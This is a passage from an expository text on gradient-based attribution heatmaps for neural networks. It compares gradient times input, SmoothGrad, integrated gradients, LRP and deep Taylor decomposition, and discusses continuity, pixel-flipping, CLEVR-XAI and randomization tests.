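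Taking absolute values before averaging makes the heatmap even harder to interpret. If a pixel's derivative is 10 in half of the copies and −10 in the other half, the ordinary average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 10. A pixel whose derivative fluctuates widely can therefore be among the brightest in the heatmap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

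The noisy copies are also unusual images. With 10 to 20 percent noise, they are visibly grainy, unlike the invisible changes that motivated the method. About half the copies of a completely white pixel are brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such impossible values also add noise, and puts their share as high as 12.6 percent in its experiment.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results mainly by eye. In a random sample of 200 photographs, they found SmoothGrad's heatmaps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, especially for objects against a uniform background. Training the network on noisy images also sharpened the heatmaps, and combining this training with SmoothGrad worked best. They leave open whether SmoothGrad works by averaging out meaningless fluctuations, since random noise may affect some textures more than others.

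## How the resulting heatmaps perform in tests

Smilkov and colleagues mostly judged heatmaps by eye, which is an unreliable way to tell whether they are right. Ancona and colleagues argue that people favour explanations close to their own expectations, even when another explanation reflects the network's behaviour better. In their example, a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while occluding one pixel at a time did not. The high scores look sensible because a zero has no strokes there. Ancona and colleagues then deleted pixels in the order of each heatmap's scores. The occlusion heatmap had the larger effect for about the first 20 pixels and integrated gradients had the larger effect after that, so which heatmap was better depended on how many pixels they deleted.

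Numerical tests avoid the bias of judging heatmaps by eye, but each measures only one property of a heatmap. Apart from the nearest-root experiment on digits, these tests usually use gradient times input to represent the one-step expansion.

### Continuity

Explanation continuity means that nearly identical inputs get similar explanations. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues measure it by the largest value of

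‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

over all pairs of different inputs x and x′. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the scores, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between the inputs. A low value is good.

For the network that computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂, gradient times input gives (2.01, 0) at the input (2.01, 1.99) and (0, 2.01) at (1.99, 2.01), although the output is 2.01 at both. The ratio of the total change in scores to the distance between the inputs is about 142 (4.02 divided by about 0.028). For (2.001, 1.999) and (1.999, 2.001), the ratio is about 1,415, and it grows without limit as the two inputs approach each other. When both inputs are in the same linear region, the ratio never exceeds 1.

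Deep Taylor decomposition gives (1.015, 0.995) and (0.995, 1.015) for the first pair, a ratio of about 1.4. Montavon and colleagues show that its scores change smoothly across the whole line x₁ = x₂.

Any jump in the scores, however small, makes the measure infinite, so it can't distinguish a heatmap with one tiny jump from one that jumps everywhere. A plot along a path of inputs is more informative. Montavon and colleagues made one with a convolutional network trained on MNIST. They moved a handwritten 2 from left to right across the image, added up the relevance in each quarter of the image, and tracked the four sums. The sums should change somewhat, because relevance should move right with the digit. But the sums from sensitivity analysis and the one-step expansion fluctuated strongly, even though the output varied relatively little. Only deep Taylor decomposition gave reasonably continuous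 curves. The evidence is a plot for one digit, without a numerical score.

Continuity also doesn't show that the scores are right. Giving each input half the output would produce the same scores, (1.005, 1.005), on both sides of the line. And a heatmap should sometimes change even when the input barely does. In *Robust Explainability* (2021), Nielsen, Dera and colleagues want heatmaps to be stable under small changes that don't affect the network's decision, but to change significantly when an adversarial alteration reverses it.

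### Pixel-flipping

A second test, pixel-flipping, checks whether the features with the highest scores affect the output most. It removes features one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the output after each removal. The result is the area under the curve of these outputs. A small area means that the output fell quickly, so the heatmap had identified important features.

At (3, 2), gradient times input gives the scores (3, 0), so pixel-flipping removes x₁ first. The maximum network's output then goes from 3 to 2 to 0, and the area under the curve is 3.5. In the opposite order it goes from 3 to 3 to 0, with an area of 4.5. The smaller area shows that gradient times input ranks the two inputs correctly. Deep Taylor decomposition gives (2, 1) and also gets 3.5, because only the order of the scores matters. Pixel-flipping therefore doesn't test whether the scores have the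 right size. It also doesn't detect the jump in the scores at x₁ = x₂, because removing the larger input first is the better order on both sides.

Montavon and colleagues applied the test to their MNIST network by blackening 4 × 4 pixel patches. The output fell faster with deep Taylor decomposition than with either sensitivity analysis or the one-step expansion. They present this as an illustration of the procedure. They plot the curves but don't give the areas, so we can't say how large the difference was.

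These digits have a black background, so a black patch looks like a gap in a stroke. In a photograph, the sharp edges of a black patch may themselves lower the output. Montavon and colleagues recommend keeping the altered image as close as possible to the kind of data the network was trained on. *MambaLIFT* (2026) tests explanations of VMamba, an image classifier, by replacing pixels with the mean colour in 1,000 images, then repeats the test with blurred pixels because the results depend on the replacement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists two more choices that affect such tests: the size of the removed pieces, and whether we track the output for the predicted class or the correct one.

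The test also depends on whether the replacement colour matches the reference point of the scores. Gradient times input scores each pixel relative to black, so blackening pixels tests the change that the scores describe, while replacing them with the mean colour tests a different change.

### Removing random sets of features

Pixel-flipping tests one order of removal per heatmap. Ancona and colleagues tested many sets of features to measure how close each method comes to satisfying sensitivity-n. For a given n, they drew 100 random sets of n features from an input and computed the correlation between the sum of a set's scores and the fall in the output when that set was removed. They averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs and varied n from 1 to about 80 percent of the features.

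Correlation is a weaker requirement than the property itself. If every score were three times too large, the sums would be wrong for every set of features, but the correlation would still be perfect.

The networks included several MNIST classifiers with different activation functions, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and Inception V3, a much larger photograph classifier. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients, all poorly predicted whether a set of pixels raised or lowered the output. Ancona and colleagues connect this to the rapid pixel-to-pixel noise in the heatmaps. Integrating the gradient along a path evidently didn't remove the problem in a network this large.

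Occlusion has a perfect correlation at n = 1 because it measures exactly the effect of removing one feature. In every experiment, its correlation declined as n grew. For larger sets of features, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP, which better capture the joint effect of many features. They report the correlations as curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the distances between them.

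### CLEVR-XAI

Another way to avoid unnatural images is to leave the image unaltered and use a task where we know which part of it contains the answer. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes on a grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A good heatmap should highlight the cyan sphere and not the other two to nine objects. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex questions that can involve several.

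The network combines a small convolutional network for the image with a recurrent network for the question, and it answers 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues gave each heatmap two scores between 0 and 1:

- *Mass accuracy* is the share of the total relevance that falls on the object.
- *Rank accuracy* takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object has pixels, and gives the share of them that lie on it.

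The table shows averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly. Large targets are objects with more than 1,000 visible pixels. The last column counts relevance on any object, including those unrelated to the question. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as they pass back through each ReLU.

| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, large targets | Mass, all objects |
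|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Gradient times input came last in the first two columns. Its mass accuracy also varied widely from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Only Grad-CAM and Deconvnet, two methods not shown here, did worse overall. The order was largely the same for complex questions, where, under the strictest definition of the relevant objects, gradient times input had a mass accuracy of 0.39 and LRP had 0.82.

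LRP did so well only with suitable propagation rules. When Arras and colleagues used the ε-rule in every layer, with an ε of 0.001, LRP performed very poorly. We would expect this, because with such a small ε the rule is nearly the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network.

These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, then reported the best result. For gradient times input, the variants included one with squared derivatives. SmoothGrad benefited especially from this tuning. With the noise level and number of copies its inventors recommend, its mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower and little better than the plain gradient's. Samek, a co-author of the study, also helped to develop LRP.

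The reference point had a larger effect than most differences between methods. Integrated gradients reached a mass accuracy of 0.71 with the mean colour of the images as its reference, but only 0.27 with a black reference, well below gradient times input. The grey surface in these scenes differs from black everywhere, so all of it can receive relevance. Arras and colleagues expect, but did not test, that gradient times input would also do better if the pixel values were shifted to a mean of zero, which would bring the background close to zero.

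### Randomized networks

An explanation of a network should change when we destroy what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They used Inception V3 on photographs and smaller networks on MNIST and on pictures of clothing.

In the gradient times input heatmap for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized many of the network's layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar to the original. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original heatmap dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. So the scores did depend on the learned weights, but a viewer looking for the bird would miss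 this.

The outline in a gradient-times-input heatmap comes from the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random vectors instead of gradients and found that the structure of the image dominated the product, especially when most pixels were zero. Suppose 684 of the 784 pixels in a digit image are black, with a value of zero. They score zero whatever the gradient is, so the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one agree exactly on 87 percent of the image.

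A second test trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. The network can memorize them, with more than 95 percent accuracy on the training images, but it learns nothing that helps it recognize new ones. Its gradient times input heatmap for a zero still showed the digit, although many of the signs had changed. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, where the shape of a 3 remained visible after training on randomized data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), integrated gradients heatmaps for shuffled labels kept the structure of the input only if the scores included the multiplication by the input, and otherwise looked random.

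Adebayo and colleagues count the plain gradient among the methods that pass, but passing is weak evidence of quality, since a heatmap of fresh random numbers would also change completely. The 2021 study adds that randomizing the weights may make the function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Some of the change in a heatmap could therefore come from added noise rather than the loss of what the network had learned.

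### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons often include the plain gradient or a method related to gradient times input. The table shows results from *Playing the network backward* (2026). The first column is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The other two measure how much of the output remains under pixel-flipping and how much the heatmap changes when the input changes slightly. Lower values are better for both.

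| Method | Highest pixel on object | Pixel-flipping | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 | 1.448 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 5.17 | 0.735 |
| LRP with the ε-rule, ε = 0.5 | 0.775 | 5.14 | 1.246 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 0.842 | 4.53 | 0.633 |

The ε-rule is the closest method here to gradient times input, though ε is large enough to make the two differ. It was about as good as SmoothGrad in the first two columns but almost as unstable as the plain gradient. The γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, did best in all three columns. The results agree with the older tests about the plain gradient, but they don't include a score for gradient times input itself.

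Benchmarks for tabular data use gradient times input directly. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes it as a baseline, alongside integrated gradients. Before comparing methods, the benchmark takes the absolute value of every score and rescales the scores to sum to 1. This makes the methods comparable but discards the signs, the part of gradient times input that responded most clearly to randomized weights.

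*XAI-Units* (2025) tests explanation methods on small models with known formulas. Even for these models, the benchmark's correct scores depend on the chosen baseline input, just as the bank applicant's scores depended on the root. A method can therefore fail a test simply because it uses a different reference.

### Whether a noisy heatmap is a wrong one

The main objection to these tests follows from Mehrpanah and colleagues' view that a noisy heatmap may accurately describe the network. At (2.01, 1.99), the output of the maximum network equals x₁, and a tiny change to x₂ has no effect on it. At (1.99, 2.01), the two inputs swap roles. The scores are therefore right to jump between these points, but the jump leads to a worse result on a continuity test.

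But the scores should also reflect how much each input contributed, which we can check by removing each input in turn. At (2.01, 1.99), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 0.02 and setting x₂ to zero changes nothing, so gradient times input is wrong by 1.99 for x₁ and right for x₂. The deep Taylor scores of (1.015, 0.995) are steadier but no more accurate by this measure, since they are wrong by 0.995 for each input, which also totals 1.99. No heatmap that satisfies conservation can have a smaller total error, because its scores must sum to 2.01 while the two effects sum to 0.02.

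Tests on larger networks give better reasons to distrust the scattered scores. In Montavon and colleagues' example, removing the highest-scoring pixels first lowered the output faster when the scores came from the smoother deep Taylor heatmap, which suggests that the scattered scores are worse at identifying the pixels the network depends on. In CLEVR-XAI, gradient times input placed 44 percent of its relevance on a plain grey surface that contains no information about the answer.

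A surface can be uninformative and still affect the output, so that figure doesn't prove that the scores are unfaithful. Gradient times input uses black as its reference, and turning the whole surface black might change the network's answer. Integrated gradients, which accounts exactly for the change in output from a black image to the actual one, put even less relevance on the target. Part of the low score may therefore come from a poorly chosen reference instead of noise. But the plain gradient uses no reference and also did badly, with 34 percent of its relevance on the background, so the choice of reference can't be the whole explanation.

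The tests also give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation scored 0.58 in mass accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, clearly above gradient times input, but its heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network. They conclude that it is unsuitable for tasks that require an explanation faithful to the model. Arras and colleagues reply that randomization tests are too far removed from the prediction to compare methods in detail. Both sides have a point, since a heatmap that ignores the weights can land on the right object if it mostly picks out visible shapes, and depending on every weight doesn't make a heatmap useful. Some LRP rules show the same mixed results.

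Removing pixels creates unnatural images, but this is less of a problem if we retrain the classifier on them, as Srinivas and Fleuret did. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recounts that several methods performed about as well as random rankings in a benchmark of this kind, and that later work found filling in the removed pixels with a fixed value can distort such results. Arras and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the retrained network isn't the one we wanted to explain. It may learn to use pixels that the original network ignored.

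Ground-truth tests use the original network and unaltered images, but they assume the network relies on the same parts of an image as a person would. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their network could use an object's shadow, which lies outside the object's outline, to identify its shape. They tested the assumption with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. Gradient times input scored 0.42 on these questions, almost the same as before, so misplaced ground truth is unlikely to explain its low score.

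### Where gradient times input does well

Gradient times input performs best on models that are nearly linear. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each word contributed to the output almost independently, and all the methods gave equivalent scores, with close to the maximum correlation for almost every number of removed words. Gradient times input, which needs only a single backward pass, therefore did as well as integrated gradients or removing the words one at a time.

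Gradient times input can also do well on small nonlinear networks. On an MNIST network with smooth tanh activations, it came closer to occlusion's results than the other gradient-based methods did. Ancona and colleagues infer that the slope at the input was close to the average slope as a pixel changed from zero to its actual value. For this network, using one gradient caused little error, at least for single pixels.

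In CLEVR-XAI, gradient times input performed much better on large objects. For large targets, its mass accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.77, close to the 0.80 of integrated gradients, and its median was 0.89 against 0.90. It was still less precise about which pixels mattered most, with a rank accuracy of 0.52 against 0.65. So it can be a reasonable way to find a large object that dominates a prediction, with a fraction of the computation, but it is much less reliable for small objects.

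## Whether expanding layer by layer avoids the failure

Gradient times input works well when a model is nearly linear, but a whole network rarely is. A single ReLU neuron is easier to expand because it has only one kink and a short formula gives its root. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each neuron separately instead of expanding the whole network once. Its heatmaps are steadier and more complete than those from a single expansion. But the theory doesn't determine which root points to use, and the recommended rule for hidden layers can produce almost the same heatmap for every class.

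### From cheaper roots to steadier scores

Montavon and colleagues proposed expanding layer by layer in 2015 to avoid the slow, non-convex search for the nearest root. They argued that a deep network consists of simple functions linking each layer to the next, and that the roots of these functions should be easier to find. In their example, a network recognizes a cat. Near the output, the method only has to identify the neurons that represent the cat. By the time it reaches the pixels, most of the relevance has gone to neurons that respond to the cat's part of the image. The procedure takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

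The argument about noisy gradients came later. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Montavon's group gave shattered gradients as a reason for expanding layer by layer in a 2019 work. Samek, Arras and colleagues give the same reason in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They also criticize the reference point that leads to gradient times input, an almost black copy of x. It is usually far from x, which they say causes spurious negative scores. They write that methods that propagate relevance backwards avoid gradient shattering. This can't be true of all such methods, because LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input. Whether propagation removes the noise must depend on the propagation rule.

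### One expansion per neuron

The method starts at the output, whose relevance is f(x), and works backwards. Suppose neuron k has relevance Rₖ, which we want to divide among the activations aⱼ of the layer below.

1. Write the relevance as Rₖ = aₖ · cₖ, where aₖ is the neuron's activation, and treat cₖ as a positive constant. The relevance then behaves like a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are cₖ times the original ones.
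2. Choose a direction v and move the lower activations against it until the neuron's weighted sum zₖ reaches zero. The root is at aⱼ − vⱼ · zₖ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢₖ.
3. Multiply each activation's change by its slope, wⱼₖcₖ. Since zₖcₖ = Rₖ, neuron j receives (vⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢₖ) · Rₖ.
4. Add up what neuron j receives from all the neurons above it, and repeat one layer down.

At the root, the neuron is at its kink, so the method uses the slope from the side where the neuron is active. The constant cₖ cancels out, so there is no need to compute it.

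Each choice of v gives a different propagation rule. Montavon and colleagues derived three main ones:

- The w²-rule sets v equal to the weights, which leads to the neuron's nearest root. Neuron j receives a share proportional to wⱼₖ². This suits inputs that can take any value.
- The z⁺-rule lowers only the activations with positive weights, all by the same proportion. Neuron j receives a share proportional to aⱼwⱼₖ⁺, where wⱼₖ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. This suits layers that follow a ReLU, where activations can't be negative.
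- The box rule suits pixels, which have a darkest and a brightest permissible value. It moves pixels with positive weights towards the darkest value and pixels with negative weights towards the brightest.

If the bias is zero or negative, the z⁺-rule needs no search for a root, because it always reaches one by the time it has reduced the activations with positive weights to zero. For CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance.

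In all three rules, the shares of a neuron's relevance sum to 1, so the scores add up to the output even if cₖ is far from constant. Checking the sum therefore can't reveal an error in the first step, whereas in the one-step expansion a gap between the scores and the output reveals the remainder.

The first step is exact for a network with one hidden layer whose activations are simply added up, since every cₖ is then 1. In deeper networks it is an approximation. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues show that the z⁺-rule again produces relevance of the form aⱼ · cⱼ, with

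cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · (aₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺) · cₖ.

They argue that cⱼ is nearly constant because any one activation affects it only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect. In 2015 they had also tried training a small model to predict each neuron's relevance, which doesn't require this assumption. On handwritten digits, this method's heatmaps were about as good as those of the simpler version.

### The maximum network at (3, 2)

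In the small network that computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂, the output at (3, 2) consists of 0.5 from h₁ and 2.5 from h₃. The z⁺-rule assigns these amounts to the two neurons, as LRP-0 did, but divides them differently between the inputs. Since h₁ = x₁ − x₂ has a positive weight only for x₁, the rule gives the whole 0.5 to x₁. Since both weights in h₃ = x₁ + x₂ are positive, it splits the 2.5 in the ratio 3 to 2, giving 1.5 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. In total, x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 1.

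The two neurons have different roots. For h₁, the rule lowers x₁ from 3 to 2 and leaves x₂ at 2, which gives (2, 2). For h₃, it lowers both inputs to zero. The heatmap therefore combines comparisons with two different points. The network outputs 2 at (2, 2), so that point isn't a root of the whole network.

The table shows several rules applied to the lower layer. The γ-rule lowers every activation, but lowers those with positive weights 1 + γ times as fast as the others. It equals LRP-0 when γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows.

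| Rule | Root for h₁ | Root for h₃ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (2.25, 0.75) |
| z⁺-rule | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Box rule, inputs from 0 to 4 | (2.4, 2.4) | (0, 0) | (1.8, 1.2) |
| w²-rule | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Every row sums to 3. As with the bank applicant, the scores depend on the roots, but now we must choose a root for every neuron.

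The z⁺ scores also vary continuously. They are x₁ − x₂/2 and x₂/2 where x₁ is larger, and x₁/2 and x₂ − x₁/2 where x₂ is larger. On the line x₁ = x₂, both pairs of formulas give each input half the output. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ rises from 2.99 to 3.01, the scores change only from (1.505, 1.495) to (1.5, 1.51), whereas the gradient times input scores jump.

The factor c is also not constant in this example. For x₁, it is the score divided by x₁, or 1 − x₂/(2x₁) where x₁ is larger. With x₁ = 3, it falls from 1 when x₂ is 0 to about 0.67 when x₂ is 2 and 0.5 when x₂ is 3. If the network had another layer below, the next expansion would treat this factor as a constant even though it can halve. The approximation may be better in large networks, since a network with only two inputs has little dilution.

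### How the z⁺-rule smooths the gradient

We can see where the continuity comes from by comparing the formula for cⱼ with the chain rule for the gradient:

∂f/∂aⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · sₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ,

where sₖ is 1 if neuron k is on and 0 if it is off. The z⁺-rule makes two changes to this formula.

First, it replaces the switch sₖ with the fraction aₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺, the share of the neuron's positive input that remains after subtracting the negative input and the bias. For h₁, this fraction is (x₁ − x₂)/x₁. With x₁ fixed at 3, it shrinks from 1/3 at x₂ = 2 to zero as x₂ approaches 3, so the neuron already has little influence just before it switches off. The switch, by contrast, stays at 1 until x₂ reaches 3 and then drops to 0.

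Second, the z⁺-rule leaves negative weights out of the sum, so they affect the result only through the activations. This prevents the cancellation that can occur in the gradient, where large positive and negative terms can nearly cancel and one neuron switching off can then change the total a great deal.

Unlike SmoothGrad, the z⁺-rule needs no noisy copies of the image. But smooth scores can still be uninformative. In this network, the w²-rule always assigns half the output to each input, so its scores are continuous but don't show which input is larger.

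### Heatmaps of digits and photographs

In 2015, Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on the same pairs of handwritten digits they used for the nearest root. For the network with one hidden layer, the w²-rule gave heatmaps similar to those from the nearest root, but blurrier and not quite aligned with the strokes. The box rule's heatmaps were also blurred but covered the whole digit and aligned well with it. With both rules, the scores summed to the output. Adding a second hidden layer made the one-step heatmaps noisy but hardly changed the deep Taylor heatmaps.

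They also applied the box rule to the first layer of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet and the z⁺-rule to the other layers. In eight photographs, the heatmaps usually covered the whole object, including both frogs in a picture of two. The heatmaps were less successful with sheep against a background of similar colour and with a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance fell on the surroundings. Sensitivity analysis assigned most of the relevance to a few pixels.

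This is good evidence that the heatmaps highlight objects, though Montavon and colleagues judged them by eye. It is weaker evidence that they explain the classification. If a frog is the only noticeable object in a photograph, a heatmap that highlights the most noticeable object will look right even if it is unrelated to the "frog" output.

### Whether layer-wise roots have more room

Roots of the whole network are hard to use partly because the expansion is guaranteed to be valid only within one linear region. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding one neuron at a time does not loosen this restriction. The relevance that reaches a neuron depends on all the layers above it, and its slope can change when any neuron in those layers switches on or off. At each layer, the region where a root is valid is therefore no larger than the linear region of the rest of the network, from that layer to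 the output. For the expansion that reaches the pixels, the rest of the network is the whole network, so the region is no larger than in the one-step expansion.

The propagation rules don't check this condition, because their formula for the root uses the weights and bias of only one neuron. To see how often the roots violate it, Sixt and Landgraf built a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten neurons. The weights were random, and none of the biases were positive, as the theory requires. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output was above 0.1, computed the roots explicitly, and compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input.

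With the γ-rule at γ = 1, the gradients were equal for only 38.70 percent of the roots, when they should be equal for all of them. LRP-0, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule also fell short of 100 percent. Points in different regions can have the same gradient, so the share of valid roots could be even lower. For 13.85 percent of the γ-rule's roots, the network's output was exactly the same as at the input, so moving to the root removed none of the output to be explained.

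The network was tiny and untrained. Sixt and Landgraf consider it sufficient because they only want to refute a general guarantee, which takes one counterexample. They expect deeper networks to do worse, but this relies on the number of regions growing exponentially, which Hanin and Rolnick didn't find in practice. The percentages may therefore not carry over to trained image classifiers. The experiment also doesn't measure how wrong the resulting scores are.

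The simplified neuron from the first step treats cₖ as a constant. Sixt and Landgraf point out that cₖ can't be constant everywhere, and that treating it as constant is justified only if the root stays in the same linear region. Many of the roots violate this condition, and for those roots the method can't be defended on the grounds that each expansion is exact for the simplified neuron.

Replacing ReLUs with smooth activation functions would remove the regions but introduce higher-order derivatives. Each expansion differentiates an expression that already contains derivatives from the layer above, so Sixt and Landgraf show that a network with n layers involves derivatives of order n. They consider it unclear how these derivatives behave.

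### Fixed roots and moving roots

Suppose that every root does satisfy the condition. Sixt and Landgraf show that the result then depends on whether the roots move when the input changes slightly. If they stay fixed and the neurons in the first layer share a root r with no relevance left over there, the layer-by-layer scores are

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

with the derivative taken at x. With r at the origin, this is gradient times input. In the maximum network at (3, 2), x₂ gets a score of zero for every shared root, because its derivative is zero.

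Giving each neuron its own fixed root changes the scores only by a constant, so how they respond to the input still depends entirely on the gradient. If we hold the root of h₁ at (2, 2) and the root of h₃ at (0, 0), the scores near (3, 2) are (x₁ − 1, 1). This is gradient times input, (x₁, 0), with one unit moved from x₁ to x₂.

Using one fixed root per linear region would be a reasonable choice. As Sixt and Landgraf note, it would save computation, and the theory allows the root to jump at the boundary between regions. Expanding layer by layer therefore doesn't by itself make the scores more stable than the gradient. The z⁺-rule is smooth because of its particular roots, which move with the input.

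Roots that move create the opposite problem of too much freedom. Suppose a hidden activation a receives the relevance a − ã, where ã is its value at the root. The slope of this relevance with respect to a is 1 if ã is fixed, 0.1 if ã rises by 0.9 whenever a rises by 1, and −1 if ã rises by 2. The expansion one layer down multiplies by this slope, and the theory doesn't limit how fast ã may change with a. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that an analyst can justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots.

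The maximum network already has some of this freedom in its first layer. For h₁, any point (r, r) with r ≥ 0 is a permissible root and gives an exact expansion. If h₃ keeps its root at the origin, the scores for the whole network at (3, 2) are

(3 − r/2, r/2).

The scores are (3, 0) with r = 0, (2, 1) with r = 2, and (0, 3) with r = 6, which attributes the whole output to the input that isn't the maximum. All three pairs sum to 3 and contain no negative scores. We could reject r = 6 because that root is far from the input, but the nearest root has r = 2.5, while the z⁺-rule gives r = 2 because it finds the nearest root only along the line it searches.

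This criticism applies to the theory more than to any single rule. Someone who chooses the z⁺-rule in advance gets one heatmap per prediction and can't adjust it afterwards. But the theory gives little reason to prefer that rule to the γ-rule, which produces (2.25, 0.75). Montavon and colleagues originally chose rules based on the values a layer's inputs can take, which still leaves several possibilities. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which are the only scores that satisfy a certain set of four axioms, while deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

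### Why z⁺ heatmaps barely depend on the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the z⁺-rule's heatmaps are almost independent of the network's later layers, including the last one, which determines the predicted class.

For a given image, the activations determine how each neuron divides its relevance, and this division is the same for every class. Only the relevance at the output differs between classes. Each layer mixes this relevance in nonnegative proportions as it passes down, and the difference between the classes shrinks.

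Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 0.3 to the second. The second passes 0.4 to the first neuron below and 0.6 to the second. The explanation for class A starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and the explanation for class B starts with all the relevance on the second.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
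|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the two explanations are practically the same. The scores in each still sum to 1, so a test of conservation wouldn't detect the problem.

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Programs usually rescale heatmaps before displaying them, so even the size of that multiple is lost. The proof is about an infinite sequence of layers, so they also measured how quickly the product converges in real networks. For each of 200 images, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with five random vectors in turn, propagated these back, and computed the cosine similarity of the results,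 which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

On VGG-16 and the residual network ResNet-50, the vectors became almost parallel under the z⁺-rule. Even in a six-layer network, the median similarity was above 0.999999. For one photograph, VGG-16's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT didn't have this problem. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative relevance can affect each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, its vectors became parallel too.

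Negative relevance therefore helps to distinguish explanations of different classes. Bach and colleagues' αβ-rule includes it by weighting positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, where α − β = 1. The z⁺-rule is the case where α = 1 and β = 0. The vectors still became parallel with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. Large enough values prevented this but made the heatmaps rather noisy. Removing negative contributions is one of the two changes the z⁺-rule makes to smooth the gradient, and it also removes some information about the class.

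Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. Common datasets also show only one kind of object per image, so a heatmap that always highlights that object looks correct. There had been signs, though. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues advised using few fully connected layers, because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in those layers.

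The problem may not matter much for some uses. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local features predict the disease and the scan contains little conflicting evidence.

### Mixed rules

The usual remedy is to use different rules in different layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output and the z⁺-rule or a similar rule in the convolutional layers below. LRP-0 preserves the difference between classes, and the heatmaps change when the class changes.

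Sixt and colleagues found that this only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, randomizing the network's weights changed the mixed heatmaps, but mainly by making whole areas stronger or weaker, while the fine structure within each area stayed the same. Sixt and Landgraf explain that if the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the layers above it can only scale the heatmap within an 8 × 8 grid. A mixed heatmap may therefore show which part of the image matters for a class, but the details within that part are less reliable.

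On ResNet-50, mixing the rules helped less. The network's final averaging step sends the same gradient to every position of the last convolutional layer. That layer has only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix relevance across the whole image. Another remedy subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. This makes the remaining differences visible, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the relevance vectors still become nearly parallel as they pass through the network.

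Arras and colleagues replied with evidence from CLEVR-XAI, where LRP with the z⁺-rule highlighted the objects the questions were about. They suggested that the loss of information might dominate only in very deep networks.

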